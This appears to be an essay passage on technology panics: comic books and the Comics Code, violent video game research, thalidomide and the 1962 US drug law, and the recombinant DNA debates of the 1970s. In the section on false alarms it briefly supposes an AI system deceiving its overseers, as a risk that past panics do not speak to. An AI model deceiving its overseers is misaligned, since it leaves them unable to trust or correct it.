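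In 1950 a Senate committee on organized crime, under Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, had already asked 64 public officials, eight child guidance experts and ten comic book publishers about comics and delinquency. *The Fifth Horseman* (Mitchell, 2013) reports that most of those who answered rejected the link between the two. The consensus was that delinquency was high but had leveled off since its wartime peak. Even Hoover doubted that taking comics away would reduce it. Wertham complained that the committee had printed statistics from publishers and opinions from their paid consultants. He was right to object to those, but publishers were a small minority of the people the committee had asked.

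A Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency then held three days of hearings on comics in New York in April and June 1954. The subcommittee conceded in its report that most experts thought comics unlikely to turn a well-adjusted child into a delinquent. Some thought comics might encourage a child already in trouble, or teach criminal techniques. The senators admitted that the research was thin, but concluded that the country couldn't afford to wait for more. They said publishers should remove anything that might do harm, whether or not anyone had proved that it did.

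Acting before the proof is complete can be sensible if the possible harm is grave or the precaution has few downsides. But the senators' standard would also have condemned much literature. About 200 children wrote to the subcommittee to defend their comics, and some pointed out that fairy tales, Poe and Shakespeare were full of murder too. In a Gallup poll that November, however, 70% of adults said comics were partly to blame for teenage crime.

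### The Comics Code

By the summer of 1954, sales were falling and many wholesalers were refusing to carry horror comics. *"Operation Clean-Up" and After* (Mitchell, 2013) describes how the publishers responded. They formed an association in September, and it adopted the Comics Code, a set of 41 rules, in October. Good had to triumph over evil in every story. The Code banned vampires, werewolves and the walking dead, and it barred the words "horror" and "terror" from titles. It also forbade stories that created disrespect for the police or presented divorce as desirable, and it discouraged slang. The rules restricted much more than content that might plausibly lead a child to rob a store.

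The association hired Charles Murphy, a New York City magistrate, to enforce the Code. Murphy said that in nine years on the bench he had never known anyone connected with a case to blame comics for a youngster's misdeeds. Even so, he and five reviewers read every page before publication. By late December they had rejected 126 stories and replaced 5,656 panels, most often to change how women looked.

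No law required publishers to follow the Code, but a comic without the association's seal could be hard to sell. William Gaines, whose company EC was known for horror, had proposed an industry association to study whether comics caused delinquency. The other publishers voted to ban his best-selling titles instead, and he walked out. He cancelled his horror and crime comics, and joined the association only after distributors refused to carry even their replacements. After ten months of arguments with Murphy, he gave up comic books. Dell, the largest publisher, had a wholesome reputation and could sell its comics without joining.

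The trade magazine *Printers' Ink* estimated that monthly comic book sales fell from a peak of 90 million copies in 1953 to about 40 million by the end of 1955. The Code and the bad publicity probably caused much of the decline, but the market was already overcrowded before the hearings. One publisher dropped 11 comic and detective titles at the end of 1952 for that reason. Television was also competing for children's time.

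The Code didn't satisfy the campaigners. In February 1955, Wertham brought a bullwhip and a throwing knife to a New York hearing. He had ordered them through an advertisement in a comic that carried the Code's seal. By July, 13 states had banned crime, horror or sex comics or restricted their sale to adults.

### What Wertham left out

Wertham's papers became widely available at the Library of Congress in 2010. Carol Tilley, who teaches library science at the University of Illinois, compared his case notes with his book and published the results in 2012. She concluded that he had "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence" (quoted in the SF Encyclopedia's *Wertham, Fredric*).

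The University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!* gives several examples of Wertham changing or omitting details about children. He presented a 13-year-old who had sexually abused another boy as a devotee of Batman. According to the notes, the boy preferred Superman, war comics and a title called *Crime Does Not Pay*, and the other boy had previously assaulted him. Wertham split the words of one 15-year-old, Carlisle, among what appear to be five boys, and left out Carlisle's remark that he had learned about robbery from the movies. He blamed comics for the truancy of Dorothy, a 13-year-old he had never met, without mentioning that she belonged to a gang, had trouble reading and had run away from home.

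*Comic book readers at the center of Fredric Wertham's lies* (Tilley, 2019) describes three more children. Wertham wrote that a boy he called Gerald had fired a pellet gun at a policeman, but another boy had fired it. Gerald, whose real name was Richard, had suffered abuse from older boys when he was eight, and his favorite character was Captain Marvel, an ordinary person who becomes strong. Vivian stole money from a lodger, and her stepmother had beaten her and wanted to put her in an institution. Ralph, who nearly strangled a younger boy, was a poor Black child with a heart condition and bad eyesight.

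Wertham's notes recorded poverty, abuse, illness, gangs and difficulty reading. All are plausible reasons for a child to get into trouble, though we can't tell from a case file why any one child did. A campaign against comics let politicians show concern for children without having to do much about these problems.

Delinquency didn't fall after the Code, and American juvenile courts handled more cases in the late 1950s than in 1954. Court caseloads also depend on the number of teenagers and how readily the police arrest them, so the figures don't rule out a small benefit. Still, if comics had been a major cause of delinquency, one would expect some improvement after their sales fell by more than half.

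### The same argument about video games

Later in 1955, the Senate Subcommittee on Juvenile Delinquency was preparing a report on television and holding hearings on films. In December 1993, Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held hearings on video games such as *Mortal Kombat*, in which a victorious fighter could tear out the loser's heart. They threatened legislation if the industry didn't rate its own products. In 1994 the industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board, which labels games by age. An M, for "Mature", marks a game as suitable for people aged 17 and over. Unlike the Comics Code, the label left publishers free to make violent games for adults.

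California went further in 2005 with a law against selling or renting violent video games to anyone under 18. The Supreme Court struck it down 7–2 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion held that games are protected speech and that California had not shown that violent games harm minors. One study the state relied on found that children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The state's main expert accepted that researchers had found similar effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons.

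The best evidence on aggression came later, from preregistered studies, in which researchers commit to a hypothesis and a method of analysis before they see the results. This matters because aggression can be scored in many ways, and a researcher who tries enough of them will probably find an effect somewhere.

Joseph Hilgard and colleagues ran such an experiment, published in 2019, with 275 male students. They modified a single shooting game to make a violent version and a less violent one that were otherwise closely matched. After playing, each student was provoked and then had a chance to retaliate. Students who had played the violent version were no more aggressive than the others. An experiment like this can detect only short-term effects.

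In other 2019 research, Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein studied behavior outside the laboratory. They asked 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15 which video games they had been playing, used official ratings to judge how violent the games were, and had a parent or carer report on each teenager's aggressive behavior over the past month. The teenagers who played more violent games were not significantly more aggressive.

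Studies that follow children over time find a small average association between playing violent games and later aggression. A 2018 analysis by Anna Prescott and colleagues pooled 24 of these studies, with more than 17,000 participants, and found a standardized effect on later physical aggression of about 0.08 after adjusting for other influences. A 2020 analysis by Aaron Drummond and colleagues pooled 28 and found a correlation of about 0.06. The square of a correlation is the share of variation it accounts for, so violent games would account for less than half of 1% of the differences in aggression between young people, even if the whole association were causal. Trends in youth violence don't suggest a large effect either. American arrests of juveniles for violent crime peaked in 1994 and fell by more than half over the next two decades, while the games became more popular and far more realistic.

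### Why the research starts over

The preregistered studies appeared 25 years after the rating board was founded. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, tries to explain why scientific evidence keeps coming so late. The title refers to Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must forever push a boulder up a hill that always rolls back down. Orben's cycle has four stages.

**Panic creation.** A new technology takes up more and more of children's free time, and adults link it to a problem that already worries them. They tend to assume that it affects every child in the same way and that society can do little to steer it. In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* cites a much older fear, Socrates' complaint that writing would make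 the young forgetful, and notes that hardly anyone worries about writing now.

In political outsourcing, politicians get favorable headlines for standing up to an industry and leave scientists to work out what to do. Scientists have an incentive to accept, because a panic brings them funding and attention.

Scientists have no shared theory of how media affect children, so they can't build on research on the last medium. They start by asking whether the new technology as a whole harms children in general, and after some years they find that the answer depends on the content, the child and the family. Researchers were already looking at such differences among film audiences in 1933 and radio listeners in 1941, but their successors began again with the broad question about video games and then social media.

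By the time good evidence exists, the technology is so embedded in daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. Before any progress is made, a newer technology sets off a new panic. The public stops worrying about the old technology, politicians no longer feel pressure to regulate it, and most people forget the research.

Orben's account fits the science of video games well, but it overstates how much policy depended on science. The comics industry adopted its Code within months of the hearings, and the games industry set up its rating board within a year, both without waiting for the evidence. Orben proposes that governments make provisional rules early and keep checking and correcting them. That would have been an improvement in 1954, when nobody arranged to check whether the Code reduced delinquency.

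### What a record of false alarms proves

*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* suggests that some fears about AI may pass, as fears about portable cameras did. The history of comic books and video games is a good reason to ask for strong evidence when somebody claims that a new medium is corrupting the young, and it has some bearing on fears about children and AI companions. It is much less relevant to whether an AI system might deceive its overseers, because neither comics nor video games could do that.

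Even for closely related technologies, the inference is weaker than it looks. Suppose that five in every 100 new technologies are dangerous and the public panics about all 100. Then we can't learn from a panic which ones are dangerous. The chance that any one of them is dangerous remains 5%, and only evidence about that technology can raise or lower it. So "they said the same about comic books" is a reason to ignore the panic, but not a reason to think the technology is safe. Orben, who is critical of technology panics, expects that somebody will eventually invent a harmful technology, if nobody has already. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed that California's law was invalid, also warned his colleagues against assuming that a new technology is basically the same as a familiar old one.

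Expert opinion also differs between comics and AI. Most of the officials and specialists who answered the Senate in 1950 thought the public was wrong about comics. Many AI researchers are as alarmed about AI as the public is, or more so. They could still be mistaken, but the comic book scare gives us no particular reason to think so.

### The four questions

Juvenile delinquency was a real harm, but nobody showed that comics caused much of it, and the evidence against violent games is hardly stronger. The reaction to comics was out of proportion by almost any standard, while the reaction to games was milder, apart from California's law and similar attempts elsewhere.

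The Comics Code was a poor remedy because it couldn't do much about delinquency that had other causes. It did make comics tamer, but it badly hurt writers and adult readers. Video game ratings have probably done little about violence either, but they give parents useful information with little burden, and stores have come to enforce them. When the Federal Trade Commission sent unaccompanied teenagers to buy M-rated games, 85% succeeded in 2000 and only 13% in 2010.

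The game ratings are still in use, and the Comics Code lasted until 2011, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, although the Code's administrators allowed vampires again in 1971 and Marvel stopped using it in 2001. The Code outlived the fear of comics by decades, so a rule's survival is poor evidence that it was ever needed.

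## Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

Thalidomide is the best argument for public alarm. Unlike comic books, it caused the harm people blamed it for, and the American law that followed is still the basis of drug regulation more than 60 years later. But the law's best-known requirement, that companies prove a drug works, had little to do with the harm thalidomide caused.

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 as an over-the-counter sedative, and many women took it for morning sickness. According to *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis*, companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe. But the drug stopped an embryo's limbs from forming if the mother took it at the wrong point in early pregnancy. Some babies had hands attached directly to their shoulders, a condition doctors had hardly ever seen. Others had damaged eyes, ears or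 internal organs. In November 1961 the geneticist Widukind Lenz traced the injuries to thalidomide, and Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany that month. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* puts the number of injured children at about 5,000 in that country and at least 10,000 worldwide. Many more died in the womb.

### A near miss in the United States

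A 1938 law required American companies to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency didn't object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide under the name Kevadon. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had been at the FDA for less than a month.

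Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster* (1962) reports that Kelsey was bothered that the drug didn't put animals to sleep, since this meant it might work differently in people in other ways too. She then read a British report that it could cause tingling in patients' nerves. She had worked on malaria drugs during the war, and she suspected that a mild effect on adults might mean a serious one on the unborn. She kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60-day clock each time. Merrell pressed her to hurry, but she had held the drug up for more than a year when the news came from Germany.

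So the existing law kept thalidomide off the American market, but only because a stubborn official used it. The law also had a large loophole that let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for testing, with almost no supervision. *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977) reports that Merrell distributed over 2.5 million tablets to about 1,200 doctors, who gave them to some 20,000 patients. At least 624 of the patients were pregnant. The doctors had no legal duty to tell anyone that the drug was experimental.

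Seidman counts ten injured babies whose mothers got the drug from American sources and took it in the first three months of pregnancy. The FDA's history, *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, reports 17 births tied to thalidomide in the United States. Neither figure is certain, because nobody knew how many tablets each doctor had handed out.

On November 30, 1961, Merrell told Kelsey about the German withdrawal. But according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*, the company sent warnings only to the 37 doctors named in its application. Tablets stayed in circulation for months.

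### How a price bill became a safety bill

Senator Estes Kefauver, whose committee had asked about comic books in 1950, had been investigating the drug industry since 1959. His main complaint was that medicines cost too much. Wilkening (2019), in *The price of pills*, notes that spending on prescription drugs was helping to raise health care costs, and that federal investigators had already looked into antibiotic prices in 1958. Kefauver also thought that extravagant advertising misled patients. His bill therefore combined measures to lower prices with a requirement that companies prove their drugs work, because any money spent on a useless drug is wasted.

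A few weeks before thalidomide became front-page news, Kefauver's opponents in the Senate gutted the bill at a meeting he didn't know was taking place.

The thalidomide story was already in print by then. *Time* had run an article headed "Sleeping Pill Nightmare" in February 1962, which gave the drug's American brand name, and the *New York Times* had covered the story on page 37 in April. Few readers seem to have noticed either article. In July an aide to Kefauver tipped off the *Washington Post* that Kelsey, an FDA official, had fought to keep the drug off the American market. The paper gave the story to Morton Mintz, who had never written about medicines but had "a capacity for outrage", as he recalls in Nieman Reports' *Voyages of Discovery Into New Media*. His profile of Kelsey appeared on the front page on July 15. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, quoted in Asterisk, calls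 it "a carefully timed leak".

Eight days later, the *Arizona Republic* reported that a local woman who had taken thalidomide was about to have an abortion. She was Sherri Chessen, the host of a children's television program, and her husband had brought the tablets back from England. The hospital cancelled the operation after the publicity, and she had to go to Sweden for it. On August 1 President Kennedy opened a press conference by calling for better protection against dangerous and worthless drugs. The following week he gave Kelsey a medal.

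This looks a lot like an availability cascade. The facts had been public since February, but they had little effect until the press linked them to a heroine and a victim. Kefauver's staff were moral entrepreneurs who timed their leak carefully, but the story they leaked was true.

Kefauver reintroduced his bill with provisions that the FDA had drafted to prevent another thalidomide. Both houses passed it unanimously, and Kennedy signed it on October 10, 1962, less than three months after Mintz's article. The law, which became known as the Kefauver-Harris Amendment, left out most of the measures on prices, the issue that had started the effort.

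### Which parts of the law fit the disaster

The law changed several things at once, and they bear on thalidomide very differently.

| Change in 1962 | Relevance to thalidomide |
|---|---|
| Companies must prove effectiveness with well-controlled studies | Slight, because thalidomide worked as a sedative |
| No drug goes on sale until the FDA approves it | Some, because Kelsey would not have had to race a 60-day clock |
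| Companies must submit animal results and a trial plan before testing a drug on people | Great, because Merrell had handed out its tablets without either check |
| Patients in trials must give informed consent | Great, because the women had no right to know that the drug was experimental |
| Companies must report serious side effects | Some, because a company could no longer sit on early warnings |

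The Cato Institute (2024) argues that people misremember the law as a safety measure when its main changes concerned effectiveness. That is fair about the famous effectiveness requirement, but it understates the rules on trials. The law narrowed the testing loophole through which American babies were injured. It also required patients' consent, though doctors could skip this if they judged that asking would be bad for the patient.

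*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* (2026) judges the law more harshly, calling it a case of "crisis-driven regulatory panic". It argues in part that animal tests could have cleared thalidomide, because the drug doesn't cause birth defects in rats and mice, the animals that laboratories use most. That is a good reason not to rely on rodents alone. But the drug does injure unborn rabbits, and small, supervised human trials would have exposed far fewer women than Merrell's giveaway did.

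Congress could act within such a short policy window because most of the work was already done. Kefauver's hearings had produced three years of evidence and a bill, and the FDA could supply the missing safety provisions within weeks. If legislators had started from nothing in July, they might well have banned thalidomide and congratulated Kelsey but passed no broader law.

It also helped that Congress left the details to an agency with scientists. Whereas the Comics Code banned specific things, such as vampires, the drug law required "adequate and well-controlled" studies and let the FDA decide what counted, so the standard could rise as methods improved. There was much room for improvement, since in 1960 the FDA had approved the first contraceptive pill based on trials in which only 132 women had taken it continuously for a year or more.

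Finally, the cause of the harm was clear. One drug produced a rare and unmistakable injury, and doctors could ask mothers whether they had taken it. This made it much harder to blame the wrong thing than it had been with juvenile delinquency.

### Three in ten old drugs failed

The law also required the FDA to review the drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. This review made it possible to test whether the new requirement was needed. If nearly all the old drugs worked, doctors and patients had been sorting good drugs from bad ones without help.

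The review began in 1966, when the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to evaluate the drugs. The Academy's expert panels examined more than 3,400 products and some 16,000 claims about what they could treat. By 1984 the FDA had found 2,225 products effective and 1,051 (about three in ten) ineffective, with 167 still undecided.

"Ineffective" here means that the maker lacked substantial evidence that the drug worked, so some of the drugs rated ineffective may have helped patients. Still, they had been on sale for years without anyone showing that they helped. This was a real problem, though many people who were alarmed about deformed babies had probably never thought about it.

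The review was also very slow. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision in April 2022 on a group of antispasmodic drugs whose file dates from 1975. Six proceedings are still open, including one on amphetamines, and the drugs involved can stay on the market until the proceedings close.

### Peltzman's case against the law

In 1973 Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, published the most influential criticism of the amendment. He argued that it cost patients more than it saved them, mainly because it led companies to develop fewer new drugs. By his count, American companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs based on a compound not previously marketed) a year from 1951 to 1962, and only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

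To find out how much of the fall was due to the law, Peltzman built a model in which companies introduce more drugs when demand for medicine grows. He measured demand by such things as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. He fitted the model to the years 1948 to 1962 and used it to predict how many drugs would have appeared afterward without the law:

estimated effect of the law = new drugs predicted − new drugs introduced

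On this calculation, the law accounted for the whole decline.

Peltzman then estimated how much money the law had saved by keeping useless drugs off the market. He reasoned that if advertising had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of a new drug should have dropped over its first few years as doctors found out. He compared demand for drugs soon after their introduction with demand four years later and saw little difference, so he concluded that doctors hadn't wasted much money. He put the savings at roughly $100 million a year. He also estimated losses of $300–400 million a year from fewer drugs and less information, and another $50 million from weaker competition, which left consumers with a net loss of about $250–350 million a year.

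The estimate of savings is the weaker half. It assumes that doctors can tell when a drug isn't working, but many patients get better even without an effective drug, and Seidman points out that doctors generally can't learn much from experience without large controlled experiments. The drugs that failed the review had stayed on the market for years. Some expert ratings did support Peltzman, suggesting that fewer than 10% of new chemical entities were ineffective. Both figures could be right, because the review also covered combinations and other products that contained no new compound.

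### The replies

The first official reply was poor. At Senate hearings in 1973, FDA officials said that innovation had begun to decline before 1962, which Peltzman's model had already allowed for. They also said that the number of important new drugs had held steady, and that Americans weren't missing any valuable drug known to be safe and effective. This last claim was close to true by definition, since the FDA decided which drugs were "known" to be safe and effective. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, demanded that Peltzman name one significant drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, declined to. A year later the director of the FDA's drug bureau told another Senate hearing that the agency would modify its claim, and that the law's standards inevitably caused some delay.

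Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas made a much better objection in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). Peltzman had blamed the law for everything his model didn't explain. But companies may have been running out of easy discoveries, and safety tests were getting more expensive anyway. Thalidomide had also made doctors and manufacturers more cautious, and would have done so even without the law.

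To separate these causes, Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which faced the same scientific difficulties and had suffered far more damage from thalidomide. Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 but didn't require proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about threefold in Britain and about sixfold in the United States. Grabowski and colleagues deliberately attributed the whole British decline to causes other than regulation, and still estimated that the 1962 law had multiplied the cost of each new American drug by 1.8 to 2.3. This was more than a third of the total increase in cost.

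The law therefore explained a good deal of the decline, but Peltzman was wrong to attribute all of it to the law. *Orphans in the Market* describes how the cost of testing also made companies unwilling to develop drugs for rare diseases.

The pharmacologist William Wardell did name the missing drugs. He compared what doctors could prescribe in Britain and the United States and found that Britain had got many useful medicines sooner, with little extra harm from side effects. The FDA approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, partly because one skeptical official could block them. Wardell's examples included practolol, a heart drug that some patients tolerated better than the American alternative. Practolol later turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Wardell was counting gains and losses across many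 drugs, so this case doesn't refute him, but it shows how hard it is to tell in advance which delays are a mistake.

Politicians have little reason to correct such mistakes. The parents of an injured child can testify before Congress, but when someone dies because a drug was never developed, the family doesn't know to complain. The FDA's commissioner said in 1974 that the agency couldn't find a single congressional hearing in its history into its failure to approve a drug. The vivid injuries that got the law through Congress have also made it hard to weigh the law's drawbacks.

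### The right target and the right rule

Thalidomide did real and terrible harm. The American reaction was roughly in proportion to it, given the millions of tablets in circulation in the country. Its main fault was that it came late. A front-page story in December 1961 would have done more good than one in July 1962.

The public was right to worry about drugs that companies hadn't properly tested. The law's controls on drug trials closely addressed what had gone wrong with thalidomide. The law also required companies to prove that their drugs worked, which addressed a different problem and passed because Kefauver had already put it in a bill. That requirement turned out to be worth having, though it delayed many drugs and led companies to abandon others.

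The amount of injury the law has prevented is uncertain. Peltzman saw no significant safety benefit by the early 1970s, and Britain had no second disaster like thalidomide under looser rules. Approval also does not guarantee safety. Mintz cites an estimate that Vioxx, a painkiller the FDA approved in 1999, caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and strokes.

Companies still have to prove that a drug works before they can sell it. Thalidomide itself met that standard in 1998, when the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict precautions against pregnancy. Doctors now also use it to treat multiple myeloma, a cancer of the blood.

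## Genetic engineering: the laboratory scare of the 1970s and Europe's food backlash

Genetic engineering has set off two large scares. In the 1970s, American biologists warned that their own experiments might create dangerous germs, and the government adopted strict rules that it began to loosen within three years. In the late 1990s, European shoppers turned against food from genetically modified crops, and the European Union (EU) passed rules that it agreed to loosen only in 2026. The feared harm to health didn't appear in either case, so something else must explain why the United States loosened its rules so much sooner.

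### An alarm from inside the laboratory

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join genes from a monkey virus called SV40 to a virus that infects bacteria. He then planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumors in hamsters. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a course in New York, and Robert Pollack, a biologist there, telephoned Berg to object that the altered bacteria might get into people and spread tumor genes. Berg couldn't rule this out, so he postponed the experiment.

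Recombinant DNA is DNA that biologists have joined from different sources. By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen (the biologist, not the sociologist of moral panics) had an easy way to make it, using an enzyme that leaves sticky ends on any DNA it cuts. When Boyer mentioned their results at a conference that June, two worried researchers asked for a discussion. The next morning the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). The academy put Berg in charge.

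In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

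Boyer and Cohen both signed, although they had a lot to lose from a pause. Cohen did so partly because he had learned that Berg's committee included nobody from his specialty, and he feared it would restrict his work more than its members' work. Still, Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* reports no known violation of the pause.

### Three and a half days at Asilomar

About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975 to decide whether to resume paused experiments with recombinant DNA. Sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until the meeting ended.

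The participants had very little evidence about the danger because they had stopped doing the experiments that could have revealed it. Few of them knew much about infectious disease. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had experience with disease-causing germs, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the pause without the detailed restrictions that the panel proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the conference's organizers, demanded to know what had changed in six months.

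On the third evening a group of lawyers explained who might pay if somebody fell ill, and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up making the rules. Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981, thinks this strengthened the scientists' resolve to reach their own agreement. The next day they approved a provisional statement, with only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voting against it.

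The final version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), rested on the principle that the strength of containment should match the suspected danger. It ruled out a few experiments for the time being, such as copying genes from highly dangerous germs. The participants agreed that protection should be stricter at the beginning and change as they learned more.

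The NIH, which paid for most of this research in the United States, turned the principle into detailed guidelines and released them on June 23, 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the guidelines' two scales, one for the building and one for the bacteria.

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
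| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating fine sprays |
| P3 | Negative air pressure, so that air flows into the laboratory and not out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | K-12, an ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli* that is unlikely to settle in the human bowel |
| EK2 | Weakened K-12, of which about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside |
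| EK3 | The same, with its safety confirmed by feeding it to animals |

Each experiment got a level on both scales, because neither kind of barrier was enough alone. A liter of dense culture can hold a trillion bacteria. If someone spilled a liter of the weakened strain, about 10,000 bacteria would survive (a trillion divided by 100 million), so it still mattered whether the spill could leave the room.

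### "Such as a Frankenstein"

On the day the NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on a laboratory that Harvard wanted to build for this research. Mayor Alfred Vellucci was trying to stop the work. "Something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein," he said, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*.

Two weeks later the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments at levels P3 and P4, which it later extended. It also set up a review board of eight citizens, including a doctor who specialized in infectious diseases, a public health nurse and a former city councillor. The board studied the NIH guidelines and recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead with some added safeguards. The council agreed in February, and Vellucci's proposal for a total ban failed, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA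 Research*.

The ordinance was only slightly stricter than the NIH's rules. It required safety training and put representatives of the laboratory technicians on the committees that oversaw the work. These were sensible additions, since technicians would have been among the first to catch any infection.

Vellucci's talk of a monster was typical of a moral panic, but the council paused only a small part of the research and gave ordinary residents time to question both sides. The residents reached conclusions close to those of the NIH's scientists. Cambridge Day (2026) credits the debate with leading to the biotechnology boom in the city's Kendall Square. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would probably have drawn the companies there anyway, though a settled local rule may have helped.

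### How the rules came loose

In June 1977 about 50 specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether K-12 could cause an epidemic. The evidence they heard included tests on human volunteers. Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories* reports that they unanimously concluded that nobody could turn K-12 into an epidemic germ by inserting DNA into it. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist, had answered the Berg letter in 1974 with a 16-page memorandum that asked for tighter restrictions in some respects, but by April 1977 he was urging the NIH to relax its rules for K-12.

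The NIH first made substantial cuts to its restrictions on recombinant DNA research at the end of 1978, and it made more in the following years. The Congressional Research Service (1982) wrote that many people by then thought the early estimates of risk were exaggerated.

Two and a half years is quick for a government, but the strict rules did some harm in the meantime. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher in San Francisco, copied the rat gene for insulin using a carrier that the NIH's advisory committee had approved but its director hadn't yet certified. Ullrich had misunderstood the difference between approval and certification. He destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier, which, according to Cook-Deegan, was technically inferior and less safe. The NIH certified the first carrier that July. So for a few months the safety rules required the more dangerous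 option. Such a mistake does much less damage when an agency can amend the rules itself than when they are fixed in law.

It nearly was a law. Cook-Deegan counts sixteen bills in Congress, and in March 1977, when protesters sang "We shall not be cloned" at the National Academy of Sciences, people took it for granted that one of them would pass. None did, for several reasons:

- Members disagreed about how strict to be. The first bill, partly the work of Fredrickson's staff, would mainly have replaced local rules with temporary federal ones. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes how more ambitious bills quickly overtook it.
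- Universities and scientists lobbied hard. Harvard wanted federal law to override cities like Cambridge, and it withdrew its support when an amendment weakened a House bill. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an opinion piece from the time, reports that 137 delegates to a scientific conference signed a letter against the Senate bill.
- The evidence from Falmouth arrived in the middle of the debate and made the problem look less urgent.
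- The NIH could already discipline most laboratories by cutting off their money.

Private companies didn't depend on NIH grants, which left a gap in oversight. If the fears had been correct, Congress would have looked negligent. As it turned out, the opportunity to legislate passed before Congress could write the assumptions of 1976 into law.

### Which dangers Asilomar left out

On the third morning of the conference, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. The group argued that molecular biologists couldn't regulate this research wisely by themselves and that the public should take part in the decision. The participants never formally discussed the letter. The historian Sheldon Krimsky later criticized how the organizers had chosen participants, reached decisions, handled dissent and set the boundaries of debate. He suggested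 inviting specialists in infectious disease and organizations concerned with the environment and workers' health, though he admitted that the organizers might then have lost control of the meeting.

*Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* shows that the press of the early 1970s widely discussed the genetic engineering of human beings, often in dystopian terms. The organizers of Asilomar set that question aside, along with biological weapons, and confined the agenda to laboratory accidents. Berg later defended this choice by saying that those other uses were a long way off, while safety needed an answer immediately.

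This was a fair reason to leave out ethics. Molecular biologists could work out whether a bacterium would survive in the gut, but they had no special authority on whether parents should choose their children's genes. The ethical questions were also taken up later. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, broke American rules by putting recombinant DNA into two patients abroad. That same year, leaders of the main Protestant, Catholic and Jewish organizations wrote to President Carter about the dangers of playing God. The NIH committee that had overseen laboratory safety then began reviewing gene therapy as well.

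Leaving out weapons looks worse. The treaty that bans biological weapons came into force a month after Asilomar, with no system of inspections. The Soviet Union had joined it, but spent the following years secretly engineering germs such as plague to resist antibiotics. The Berg letter's signatories had asked scientists not to spread antibiotic resistance among bacteria by accident, and the Soviet program went on to do it deliberately. No NIH guideline could have stopped this. But scientists who define a problem tend to pick the part they know how to solve, and in this case they left out the part that contained the real danger.

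### Beef, then beans

The story of Europe's food backlash begins with mad cow disease. British officials had insisted for years that people couldn't catch it from beef, and in 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, tried to feed his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras. On March 20, 1996, the government announced that a new and fatal human brain disease was probably linked to infected cattle. The disease has since killed 178 people in Britain. A public inquiry concluded in 2000 that ministers had not lied. It found that they had believed the risk was remote and had reassured people too much because they were so anxious to prevent a panic.

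Two weeks after the announcement, the EU authorized imports of soybeans that the American company Monsanto had modified to survive its weedkiller. The beans, which officials said were safe, arrived that autumn mixed with ordinary ones, and shoppers could not tell which foods contained the modified beans.

After the mad cow crisis of 1996, many Europeans had good reason to doubt that officials would tell them if a food was dangerous. If officials would call a product safe either way, their assurance is uninformative. But neither this doubt nor mad cow disease itself was evidence that genetically modified soybeans were harmful, and much of the public debate overlooked this.

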